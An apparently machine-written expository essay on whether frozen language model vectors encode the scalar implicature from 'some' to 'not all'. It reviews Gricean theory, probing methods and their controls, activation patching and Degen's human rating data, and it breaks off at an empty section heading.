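# Do pre-trained language model representations capture pragmatic implicature, or must it be learned for the task?

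## What is a scalar implicature, and what would it mean for a representation to capture it?

A scalar implicature is an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. If a teacher reports that "some students passed", most hearers conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. The inference belongs to pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the conventional meaning of their sentences. It has become a common test for language models, which learn by predicting words in very large collections of text. That text contains many uses of "some" but rarely indicates which ones mean "not all". Whether a model learns the inference from such training alone, or needs further training aimed at it, depends partly on the model and partly on what should count as having learned it.

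### "Some" and the unspoken "all"

Suppose a teacher says "Some students passed." On the literal reading, at least one student passed and possibly all did, while on the pragmatic reading, some passed but not all. The philosopher H. P. Grice supplied the standard explanation of how a hearer gets to the pragmatic reading, and van Tiel sets out its steps in *Approaches to scalar inferences*. The teacher could have said "All students passed," which is logically stronger because if all passed then some did, but the reverse does not hold. A cooperative teacher who believed the stronger sentence would have used it. The teacher used the weaker one, so presumably the teacher does not believe that all passed.

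The hearer can infer from "some" only that the teacher does not believe that all passed. We can write this as ¬B(all passed), where B means "the teacher believes that". It is also true of a teacher who has marked only half the papers and does not know whether all passed. To conclude "not all passed", the hearer must also assume that the teacher knows the results, so that either B(all passed) or B(not all passed) holds. The use of "some" rules out the first, which leaves B(not all passed).

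Linguists call an ordered pair such as some/all, or/and, possible/certain or warm/hot a scale. The members must differ in logical strength, and theorists usually also require them to share a part of speech and an area of meaning. Some scales yield the implicature far more often than others, a finding known as scalar diversity.

The teacher can cancel the implicature. "Some students passed; in fact, all did" is consistent, while "some students passed; in fact, none did" is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* uses cancellation to distinguish conversational implicatures from those that are part of a sentence's meaning. It also tests whether a speaker can state the implicature outright ("some students passed, but not all did") without sounding redundant. Context alone can also cancel the implicature, as when everyone knows that the teacher tends to understate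 things. Negation reverses the scale, so "not all students passed" suggests that some did. A system that had only learned to attach "not all" to every "some" would therefore be wrong fairly often.

Other implicatures are not tied to a particular word. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves". The answer means "no", but only because of the question and what people know about gloves. Grice called implicatures that depend on context in this way particularized, and those that a word normally carries, such as "not all" from "some", generalized.

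One sentence can carry both kinds of implicature. *Harnessing the richness of the linguistic signal to predict pragmatic inferences* (Degen, 2019) gives the example of "some of the students failed" as a reply to "Was the exam easy?" The hearer concludes that not all of the students failed and that the exam was not easy. If the question was instead whether the teacher is doing a good job, the hearer still concludes that not all failed, and also that the teacher is not doing well. A model could infer "not all" and miss the conclusion that depends on the question, so a score on examples like the one about fingerprints and gloves is weak evidence about how the model handles "some".

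### Default or context

Theorists disagree about how stable the inference from "some" to "not all" is. Stephen Levinson's book *Presumptive Meanings* (2000) treats "not all" as a default, which hearers derive automatically from the word "some" and withdraw if the context demands. According to Bultinck's (2001) *Review of Levinson, Presumptive Meanings*, Levinson argues that people articulate speech about four times more slowly than they carry out the other steps of producing and understanding it, so hearers make up the time with standing rules of thumb, such as "what isn't said, isn't". Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory has no such defaults, and holds that a hearer narrows "some" to "not all" only where this helps to make the remark relevant in the way the hearer expects. *The why and how of experimental pragmatics* (Noveck and Sperber, 2007) illustrates this with a dinner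 party at which Jane calls to Henry that some of the guests have arrived. If Henry's job is to fetch the dessert as soon as people start arriving, he need not consider whether all of them have come. If he has just asked whether everyone is there, he will take her to mean that some are still missing.

The default account predicts that nearly everyone will read "some" as "not all", and quickly. Experiments have mostly gone against it. In one that Noveck and Sperber describe, 41% of adults accepted "Some giraffes have long necks" as true, which they could do only on the literal reading. *Context in Generalized Conversational Implicatures* (Dupuy, Van der Henst and colleagues, 2016) puts the share of literal readings in earlier work at 20 to 40%, depending on the method. In its first experiment, French-speaking adults followed a story in which a boy hid all his cars, then judged a puppet's statement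 that he had hidden some cars. They rejected the statement more often when another puppet had first asked whether the boy hid *all* the cars than when it had asked only whether he hid cars. This favours the context-driven account, though Katsos and Cummins point out that evidence against defaults does not prove that one mechanism produces both kinds of implicature. On a third account, the grammar inserts a silent "only" into the sentence. Van Tiel uses the term "scalar inference" partly to avoid prejudging the matter.

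If Levinson is right, a language model could largely capture the implicature by storing "not all" with the word "some", but if Sperber and Wilson are right, it would have to infer from the surrounding conversation whether the stronger word, "all", matters.

Either way, neither a person nor a model that accepts the sentence about giraffes has made a mistake. Two adults in five would fail that item on a test that marks only "not all" as correct. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking many people how strongly a sentence suggests "not all" and using the average, called inference strength, as the target. Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019) do this in *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*. Listeners draw a stronger inference from "some of the cookies" than from "some cookies".

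### Vectors, probes and fine-tuning

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In older systems, every word had one fixed vector. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) defines a contextual word representation as a vector that depends on the entire input. In Degen's example, the company in "Apple announced the new iPhone" and the fruit in "I ate an apple" then get different vectors. "Some" could likewise get one vector in "some students passed" and another in "some students passed; in fact, all did", provided the model reads in both directions. If it reads only from left to right, the vector for "some" cannot reflect later words, so any adjustment has to appear in the vectors for those words.

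The network computes these vectors in layers, each transforming the output of the one before. It uses the last layer's vectors to assign a probability to every word that could fill the next or missing position. Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine these computations, until it predicts these words well. The result is called a base model. Developers then usually turn it into an assistant through post-training, which may include training on examples of good answers, tuning to people's preferences, and reinforcement learning.

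A researcher can test what a pre-trained model represents by feeding it sentences and recording the vectors it produces, without changing its weights. Vectors used this way are called frozen features. The researcher then trains a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from these vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes f_l(x) for the vector that layer l produces from input x, and g for the probe that maps this vector to a property z. Here x would be a sentence containing "some", and z might be its inference strength. A linear probe computes w · f_l(x) + b, a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, and training changes only w and b.

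Fine-tuning continues training on the new task, which changes the model's own weights and therefore its vectors. A middle option keeps the original model frozen but adds a trainable layer that reads the vectors of the whole sentence in order before making a prediction. Liu and colleagues call the features produced by either method task-trained contextual features. A linear probe on a single word's vector can use information about the rest of the sentence only if pre-training has already put it into that vector, whereas the added layer can get it directly from the other words' vectors.

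### Four things "captured" can mean

The weakest claim is that a simple probe can read the inference from frozen vectors. Even this claim needs a control, because the probe may have learned the task from its own labelled training examples. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes random labels that they could learn only by memorising. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, indicates how much of its success comes from the vectors. Passing this check still does not show that the model uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties from a model's vectors with high accuracy even when the model's task did not require those properties.

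A researcher can also test whether the vectors show the inference without training a probe, which removes the worry about labels. One way is to measure whether the vector for "some students passed" lies closer to that for "not all students passed" than to that for "all students passed". Another is to cluster the vectors and check whether the clusters match the two readings. These tests are harder to pass because a distance depends on every entry of the vector, and most entries may reflect topic or grammar. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes more generally that a high probe score shows that information is available, "not how much it shapes the representation". A probe can therefore succeed where distances reveal nothing. The opposite is unlikely, since a probe can easily separate vectors that already form separate groups.

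In a third sense, a model captures the implicature if its word predictions reflect it. After "some students passed", for example, it would give more probability to a continuation that fits "not all" than to one that fits "all". Researchers often report surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, which is higher for less likely continuations. The model's vectors can encode information that does not affect its predictions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the model Pythia-6.9B through pre-training and found that its vectors encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before its word predictions expressed the difference. This is possible because the last step of the network reads a vector along certain directions, while a probe can use others. Whatever does affect a prediction must be present in the last layer's vectors, because the network computes its predictions from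 them, but a probe may miss it if the probe is too simple or examines the wrong layer or word.

Last, the model may act on the inference when asked a question such as "Some students passed. Can you conclude that not all did?" Its reply is also a word prediction, but it has to understand the question first. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared measuring word probabilities directly with asking the model, on tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. For "The keys to the cabinet", one can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quote the phrase and ask which word should come next. Direct measurement generally did as well as asking or better, and Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question is not conclusive evidence that the knowledge is missing. A probe can also be right where the model's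 answer is wrong. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on classifying queries by the capabilities they require. In 29.6% of cases, a probe on the model's vectors was fully right and its stated answer was not, while in 3.6% the answer was fully right and the probe was not.

Scalar implicature does not follow Hu and Levy's pattern. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied their method to two families of instruction-tuned models, using 60 scales with 100 sentences each. The models usually favoured the pragmatic reading more often when asked than when Cho compared probabilities directly, and the two measures correlated only weakly, typically at about 0.10 to 0.25. The gap may be exaggerated, for two reasons. "The movie is not excellent" is a word longer than "The movie is excellent", and an extra word usually lowers a sentence's total probability,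 which counts against the pragmatic reading in the direct measure. In the prompts that offered two choices, the pragmatic sentence was always option 1, so a model that tended to answer "1" would have scored well without inferring anything. Still, a real gap would not be odd, because a model may miss the implicature in the bare sentence and work it out only once the question has made "all" relevant, as Henry does when he has asked whether everyone is there.

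## Why were some kinds of information said to need task-specific features?

When a probe fails, either the vectors lack the information or the probe is too weak to extract it. In 2019 Liu and colleagues tried to tell these apart by giving the same vectors to several kinds of probe. They concluded that pre-trained vectors lack some kinds of information, which a layer trained on the task has to supply. Their models are old and small by today's standards, and their tasks mostly concern grammar, but the same two explanations apply when a researcher cannot recover "not all" from the vector for "some".

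### Seventeen tasks and a linear probe

Liu and colleagues recorded frozen vectors from six models. Three were versions of ELMo, which combines a network that predicts the next word with one that predicts the previous word. Two of these versions use LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. The third uses a transformer, in which each word's vector can draw directly on those of other words. The remaining three models are also transformers. One, from OpenAI, reads only left to right, and the other two are a smaller and a larger version of BERT, which learns to fill in missing words and reads in both directions. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of text and the rest on about 800 million.

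All seventeen tasks are in English. In most of them, the probe labels single words, for instance with a part of speech, with the kind of thing a name refers to, or as needing correction. In great-grandparent prediction, it names the type of phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's grammatical tree. In conjunct identification, it identifies the words that a conjunction joins, such as "tea" and "cold milk" in "tea and cold milk". Other tasks concern pairs of words, for instance whether "Ann" and "she" refer to the same person. For these, the probe gets both words' vectors and their entry-by-entry product.

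Liu and colleagues used only linear probes in their main experiments because they wanted to know what information was easy to extract. Each probe received only the vector of the word it had to label, or the two vectors for a pair of words. They compared the results with those of the same probe trained on GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, and with those of the best earlier systems that used no pre-training, many of them designed for a single task.

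A linear probe was often sufficient. Across the ten comparisons with earlier results, the larger BERT averaged 85.07 out of 100, against 83.44 for the earlier systems and 59.94 for GloVe. On a task that asks what a preposition contributes, such as whether "at" indicates a place or a time, BERT scored 90.13, compared with 78.29 for the best earlier system. The OpenAI model had the lowest average of the six contextual models, at 75.01, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to its processing text in only one direction.

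On other tasks the probes fell well short. The larger BERT scored 84.44 at recognising names of people, places and organisations, below the earlier best of 91.38. BERT beat the earlier best of 39.83 at detecting grammatical errors, but the original two-layer ELMo scored only 29.37. ELMo's score of 38.72 on conjunct identification was also low, though there was no earlier system to compare it with.

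### Four ways of reading the same vectors

To find out why, Liu and colleagues kept the two-layer ELMo frozen and changed only the probe, replacing the linear one with a multilayer perceptron. The perceptron computes 1,024 weighted sums of the vector's entries, sets the negative ones to zero, and makes its prediction from the results. It still uses only one word's vector, but it can respond to combinations of features that a single weighted sum would miss.

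Their next probe put a small trainable LSTM between the frozen vectors and the linear layer. The LSTM processes the sentence's vectors from left to right, so its output at each word depends on that word's vector and all the earlier ones. These outputs are the task-trained contextual features. The LSTM is about as large as the perceptron. An ELMo vector has 1,024 entries, so the perceptron's hidden layer needs 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about 1.05 million, while an LSTM with 200 units needs 4 × 200 × (1,024 + 200), or about 0.98 million. To estimate the best score possible with these vectors, they also trained a much larger model, with two bidirectional LSTM layers and a perceptron on top.

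| Probe on frozen ELMo vectors | Error detection | Great-grandparent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.37 | 67.50 |
| Perceptron | 47.45 | 78.80 |
| LSTM + linear | 48.90 | 84.96 |
| Two-way LSTMs + perceptron | 48.34 | 90.38 |

In error detection, the perceptron gained 18 points over the linear probe. The LSTM, which could also use the other words' vectors, gained only slightly more, between 19 and 20 points, and even the largest model did no better. Liu and colleagues inferred that each word's own vector already contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. In name recognition, the perceptron similarly raised the score from 82.85 to 87.19 and the LSTM scored close to the perceptron, while the largest model reached 90.05.

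In great-grandparent prediction, by contrast, the perceptron gained 11 points and the LSTM gained 17. The gap was wider for conjunct identification, where the perceptron raised the score from 38.72 to 55.09, the LSTM scored far higher, and the largest model reached 87.07. The LSTM had slightly fewer weights than the perceptron, so extra weights cannot explain its lead. Liu and colleagues therefore argued that the pre-trained vectors do not contain the information these tasks need, and that the LSTM had to learn it.

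### What the LSTM's lead leaves open

However, the two probes differ in the input they receive as well as in what they can compute. In "tea and cold milk", the vector for "and" may mark the start of a second conjunct without the vector for "cold" recording that it belongs to one. A perceptron given only the vector for "cold" would fail, but an LSTM could pick up the mark at "and" and carry it forward. In that case the pre-trained model did capture the information, but spread it over several vectors. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that ELMo does not put the information into each word's own vector in a form that a perceptron of this size can learn to read.

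With enough labelled sentences, an LSTM might instead learn to find conjuncts from the words alone, in which case ELMo would contribute little. Training the same LSTM on GloVe vectors would test this. If it did nearly as well as with ELMo's vectors, the LSTM would have learned most of the task itself. If it did much worse, ELMo would have supplied much of the information, which the LSTM only had to extract.

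What information was missing depended partly on the model. A linear probe on the larger BERT scored 46.46 in error detection, almost as high as ELMo reached only with a perceptron. In conjunct identification it scored 47.76, which was 9 points better than a linear probe on ELMo but still below a perceptron on ELMo. Great-grandparent prediction barely changed, from 67.50 to 67.90. Better pre-training had thus made the information needed for error detection much easier to extract but had hardly helped with great-grandparent prediction, and one could not have predicted this difference from the ELMo results alone.

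The choice of layer also affects how much information seems to be missing. In conjunct identification, BERT scored 47.76 with layer 17 of 24 but only 34.38 with its last layer, so a researcher who tested only the last layer would have underestimated what BERT captures. Liu and colleagues found that transformers usually do best near the middle, whereas in ELMo's LSTM versions the first LSTM layer is the most useful overall. They suggest that layers specialised for predicting words lose some of the more general information.

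Another of their experiments suggests that information hard to find in one set of vectors might come from pre-training on more text or from training on a related task, without any labels for the target task. They trained copies of ELMo's architecture on one small newspaper corpus, each on a different task. Word prediction gave the best vectors on average, but for any one target task, training on a closely related task usually gave better ones. The original ELMo, which learned to predict words from a far larger collection of text, beat all of these models on average. It scored 79.05 with its best layer, compared with 66.53 for the best small-corpus model.

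### From grammar to "some"

None of the seventeen tasks involves implicature. The nearest is event factuality, in which the probe rates whether an event happened on a scale from −3 to 3. "Jo didn't remember to leave" means that Jo did not leave, whereas "Jo didn't remember leaving" does not. As with inference strength, the target is a graded judgement that depends on words other than the one whose vector the probe reads. With vectors from the larger BERT, the linear probe's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the correct ones, nearly matching the 0.77 of the best earlier system. With GloVe vectors, the correlation was 0.50.

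If implicature is like event factuality, a linear probe should do rather well, and if it is like conjunct identification, the probe should fail. There are arguments for both. The difference between "remember to leave" and "remember leaving" is part of the words' conventional meaning, so a speaker cannot cancel it, while the inference from "some" to "not all" can depend on a question asked two sentences earlier. However, some cues to the implicature are very close by, such as the "of the" in "some of the cookies", and a model that reads in both directions should have little trouble representing them in its vector for "some". The 2019 results bear on implicature only by analogy, and the analogy supports either prediction. A later study of "some" ran the experiment on BERT directly.

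### When the probe learns the task itself

Liu and colleagues took the perceptron's success in error detection to mean that the vectors already contained the information. But a perceptron with a million weights can learn a great deal from labelled examples, and it may have used the vectors for little more than identifying each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised their random-label check to measure how accurate a probe can become just by identifying words and learning their labels.

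They started from part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Knowing English doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

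On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A perceptron with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Almost all of its improvement was on the random tags. Liu and colleagues' perceptron was about the same size, so its gains in error detection might come partly from the probe's own learning. However, part-of-speech tagging is much easier than error detection, and a probe that only memorises words could not do well on errors that depend on the rest of the sentence.

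Cutting the perceptron from 1,000 hidden units to 10 left its accuracy on the real task at 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6, so most of the units had been unnecessary. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than its first, at 96.6%, but higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer makes words easier to identify and that probes use this.

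The control needs a change for "some". If every test item concerns the word "some", a random label for each word gives every item the same label. One could instead toss a coin for each noun, so that all sentences with "some students" are labelled as suggesting "not all" strongly, all those with "some cookies" weakly, and so on. Suppose people's real judgements divide the sentences evenly into strong and weak, so that guessing is right half the time. With invented figures, a linear probe might get 80% of the real labels and 56% of the coin-toss labels right, a selectivity of 24 points, while a perceptron might get 83% and 79%, a selectivity of 4 points. The perceptron's extra 3 points on the real labels mean little, since it can learn arbitrary labels almost as well. The same nouns have to appear in both training and test. If the test nouns were new, no probe could beat 50% on the coin-toss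 labels, and the control would no longer show how much a probe had memorised.

When selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe relied on the relevant structure or on something else, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that the vectors lack that structure. The control can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. Other checks had shown that this probe was the least able to learn a task by itself, but it got 74.48% of the random part-of-speech tags right, so by selectivity it looked like the worst probe. The control assumes that vectors cannot contain information about the random labels, but those labels depend only on the identity of the word, which the vectors do contain.

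### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how hard a probe has to work as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and one with probability 0.9 costs about 0.15. The whole set costs

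L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Bob needs the probe too, and that has a price. In what Voita and Titov call the variational code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces another distribution, β. The total becomes

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where KL(β ‖ α) measures how far training had to move the weights from what was agreed, and E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. A probe that needs a complicated rule pays for it in the KL term.

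Their online code gets by without sending the weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with no help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. She and Bob then both train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the labels run out:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

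If a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern, the later blocks cost very little.

On ELMo's first layer, a large perceptron correctly predicted 97.5% of real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% of random ones, but the online code needed 96 kilobits to encode the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the vectors below that layer, which do not yet reflect context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the code was still shorter for the real ones, at 173 kilobits against 302. Voita and Titov's two codes gave similar results, and changing the probe's size affected them much less than it affected accuracy.

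For implicature, the online code in effect measures how many rated sentences a probe needs before it predicts well. If the probe can tell strong from weak uses of "some" after fifty sentences, the model probably learned most of that distinction during pre-training, but if the probe needs tens of thousands, it may have learned the distinction from the ratings.

### Information that is present but hard to reach

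Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the preference for simple probes altogether. Let T be the label and R the vector. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before we see the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. What the vector tells us about the label is the difference, their mutual information:

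I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe q gives an estimate H_q(T | R), and on average this estimate is never too low. Hence

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

and a better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the truth. If the question is how much information a vector contains, there is no reason to handicap the probe.

They then show that, under one assumption, BERT's vectors for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information as the sentence itself about whether "some" suggests "not all", however good or bad the pre-training was. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, and computation cannot add information about the label T, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). The assumption is that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, which is very plausible because a sequence of vectors can take so many values. One could then in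 principle recover the sentence from the vectors, and that step cannot add information either, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S) and the two quantities must be equal.

ELMo and BERT read in both directions, so in principle even one of their vectors determines the whole sentence. The claim that the information is missing from the vectors therefore cannot be literally true. Two exceptions matter for "some". A left-to-right model's vector for "some" lacks whatever comes later in the sentence. And if the researcher leaves the conversation out of the input, neither the sentence nor the vectors contain what a hearer would have learned from it.

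Liu and colleagues' comparison does bear on how easy the information is to reach. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of access is a sensible thing to ask about, though they say it lacks a good definition, and they mention Voita and Titov's work when discussing it. I think most people who say that a model "captures" an inference also have ease of access in mind, since nobody would credit a model with understanding "some" just because its input could be reconstructed.

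In their own experiments, Pimentel and colleagues compared a vector with a control that throws the context away. They defined the gain as

G = H(T | control) − H(T | R),

the uncertainty that BERT's vector removes beyond what the word alone removes. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits. Fixed vectors for each word left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the total. BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages. In labelling the grammatical relation between two words, where context matters more, its gain was still at most about 12%. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which the theory rules out, so the probes cannot have extracted everything that was there.

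"Some" is a better test case in this respect. If every item contains the same word, a fixed vector for that word can't predict differences in inference strength, which have to come from the context. A sensible control would predict inference strength directly from visible features of the context, such as whether "of" follows "some". A probe that does no better than this control may have detected only the word "of".

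### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A vector can contain a pattern that the rest of the network does not use. To test whether the network uses a pattern, researchers change the vector and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy a vector from one run into the other, and let the model continue. For example, one could copy the vector at "passed" from "some of the students passed" into "some students passed" and check whether a continuation that fits "not all" becomes more probable. If a probe finds a difference between the two vectors but swapping them does not change the output, the model probably does not use that difference at this point.

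*Claim Laundering* (2026) examines models that judge whether an AI agent's last action took effect. Linear probes on the models' vectors detected this quite well, but the models' own scores did not reliably reflect it. Probing could not explain why, so the study used patching to locate the layers behind the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) went further and used patching results, across 25 tasks, to work out a direction for each question. Rotating a single vector towards that direction led the model to the right answer more often than the written-out reasoning from which the direction came. This is much stronger evidence that a model uses the information in its vectors than a high probe score is.

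Mismatches in the other direction are rarer but matter more for Liu and colleagues' argument. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 task-model combinations, adding a vector to the network steered its output even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to find the answer. So even a non-linear probe can miss something that affects the model's output.

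Researchers disagree about whether a model's vectors contain much more information than its output reveals. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's vectors for right and wrong answers over fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far their vectors pointed in that average direction. On factual tests, this beat picking the most probable answer by up to 32 percentage points. They concluded that the vectors contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses. But some of the advantage may have come from the fifty labelled examples, which the probability method did not use.

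Other recent studies found a smaller advantage, or none. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models generate text in the ordinary way, ten simple features of the visible answer predict whether it is correct at least as well as probes on the vectors do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that adding vectors to features of the prompt improved prediction by about 3 percentage points or less. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found a consistent but small benefit over information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one) rose by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another.

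A probe can sometimes recover information that the model's own answers don't reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, models had to track an ant's moves on a grid, and the test ruled out clues in the answer itself. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own preference between answers scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, neither did much better than chance. This study tested correct answers rather than implicature, but a probe for "not all" should likewise have to beat both the visible cues in the sentence and the best predictor that can be built from the model's word probabilities.

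### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Liu and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could supply task-specific features, as an added LSTM does. Fine-tuning also changes the model's existing vectors. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on tasks such as judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases and natural language inference. They then trained linear probes to test how well each layer still encoded parts of speech and other basic grammatical and semantic categories.

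BERT generally kept this information up to layer 9 of its 12 and lost some in the layers above, except on natural language inference, where the decline began between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the decline began around layer 5 on every task. Accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa's upper layers and more than 70% in XLNet's, but by less than 2% in the lower layers. Models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases kept more grammatical information in their upper layers than models fine-tuned on sentiment, perhaps because recognising paraphrases depends more on it, though Durrani and colleagues did not test that explanation.

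They also ranked the entries of the vectors by how much they contributed to the probe. Before fine-tuning, even the least useful 5% of RoBERTa's entries were enough to identify parts of speech with 95.3% accuracy, so the information was spread across almost the whole vector. After fine-tuning on sentiment, those entries gave 60.4%, but the most useful 5% still gave 95.6%. Fine-tuning had concentrated the information in fewer entries without removing it.

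The effects of removing layers fit this picture. RoBERTa fine-tuned on natural language inference scored 86.4 with all its layers, 84.4 without its top six, and 61.6 without its bottom six. BERT, which spreads grammatical information more evenly, fell from 84.0 to 81.2 without its top six layers and to 78.4 without its bottom six. However, removing the bottom layers damages everything computed above them, so the loss of grammatical information may not fully explain the drops.

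This makes it hard to tell from fine-tuning results what pre-training left out. If a model handles "some" correctly after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled implicatures, it may have learned the inference from the labels, or it may have learned to pass information it already encoded to the layer that produces the answer. Success after only a few examples, or on pairs such as warm/hot when the examples all used "some", would favour the second explanation. If fine-tuning on a different task removes the "not all" inference from the last layer, the model may still encode it a few layers earlier.

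## Can a trained reader recover the strength of "some but not all" from frozen word vectors?

Schuster and colleagues kept BERT frozen and trained a small network to predict, from BERT's vectors, how strongly people infer "not all" from a sentence. Its predictions correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of sentences the network had not seen. This is the closest work on "some" to Liu and colleagues' work on grammar, but the score is harder to interpret than a linear probe's because the network contains a trainable LSTM. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of LSTM to supply information they thought the vectors lacked.

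### How people understand "some" on the telephone

The ratings come from Degen's (2015) *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*. Degen collected the uses of "some" in about 650 telephone calls between strangers, then excluded those whose grammar rules out the implicature, such as "She stuck my name on some list", and a few in which "some" appeared without a noun. That left 1,363 sentences, of which Schuster and colleagues used 1,362.

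Degen recruited 243 people online and showed them each sentence after up to ten preceding utterances from the call, with a copy below it that spelled out the implicature. For example, the copy of "I like to read some of the philosophy stuff" was "I like to read some, but not all, of the philosophy stuff". People rated how similar the two were, from 1 for "very different meaning" to 7 for "same meaning". If the speaker had already conveyed "not all", adding the words should change little, so the rating should be high. A sentence's inference strength is its average rating from at least ten people.

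"I like some country music" had an average rating of 6.9, and "That would take some planning" averaged 1.4. Only 44.7% of ratings were above the midpoint and 46.6% were below it, whereas most would be near 7 if "some" meant "not all" by default. When Degen simulated random answers, the averages bunched around 4, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The real averages were much more spread out, so people were not just scattering their answers over the scale.

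Features of the sentence explained much of the variation. The strongest cue was the partitive, the "of" in "some of them". Sentences with a partitive averaged 5.0 and those without one averaged 3.5, and a difference of 0.91 points remained after Degen controlled for the other cues. This is probably because "some of them" presupposes a group that both people have in mind, and without such a group there is no "all" to deny. But the partitive does not guarantee the implicature. "I wish my mother had had some of those opportunities" averaged only 2.4, presumably because the speaker was not wishing that the mother had missed the rest.

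Ratings were 0.41 points higher when the phrase with "some" was the subject of the sentence, as in "Some kids are really having it" (5.9). They were 0.31 points higher when the speakers had already mentioned or implied the things in question. Nouns without a modifier scored 0.12 points higher than nouns with one, such as "horrible stories".

The last cue, determiner strength, concerns whether "some" picks out part of a known group or introduces an unspecified amount. Unlike the partitive, this cue is not visible in the words, so Degen collected a second set of human judgements, asking people to rate on a seven-point scale how similar each sentence was in meaning to a version without "some" or "some of". "My son needed money" means nearly the same as "my son needed some money", so "some" is weak there. "The people in our church use birth control" differs much more from "some of the people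 in our church use birth control", so there "some" is strong. Inference strength fell by half a point for each additional point of similarity.

These cues explained about 14% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the rest comes from disagreement between raters. A version of Degen's regression that used only the cues and each rater's general leniency had a correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, a useful figure to compare with the network's.

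In the rating task, people may have given "That would take some, but not all, planning" a low rating just because it sounds odd, since nobody says "that would take all planning". In a 2019 talk, Degen reported a check in which two assistants marked whether "all" could replace "some" in each sentence. Once the regression included their answers, the partitive still raised ratings by 0.72 points, and subject position and earlier mention still had clear effects. So the cues do more than show whether "all" would fit. Even so, a network that predicts these ratings will partly be predicting whether "all" makes sense in the sentence, which is only a precondition for the implicature.

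### From vectors to a predicted rating

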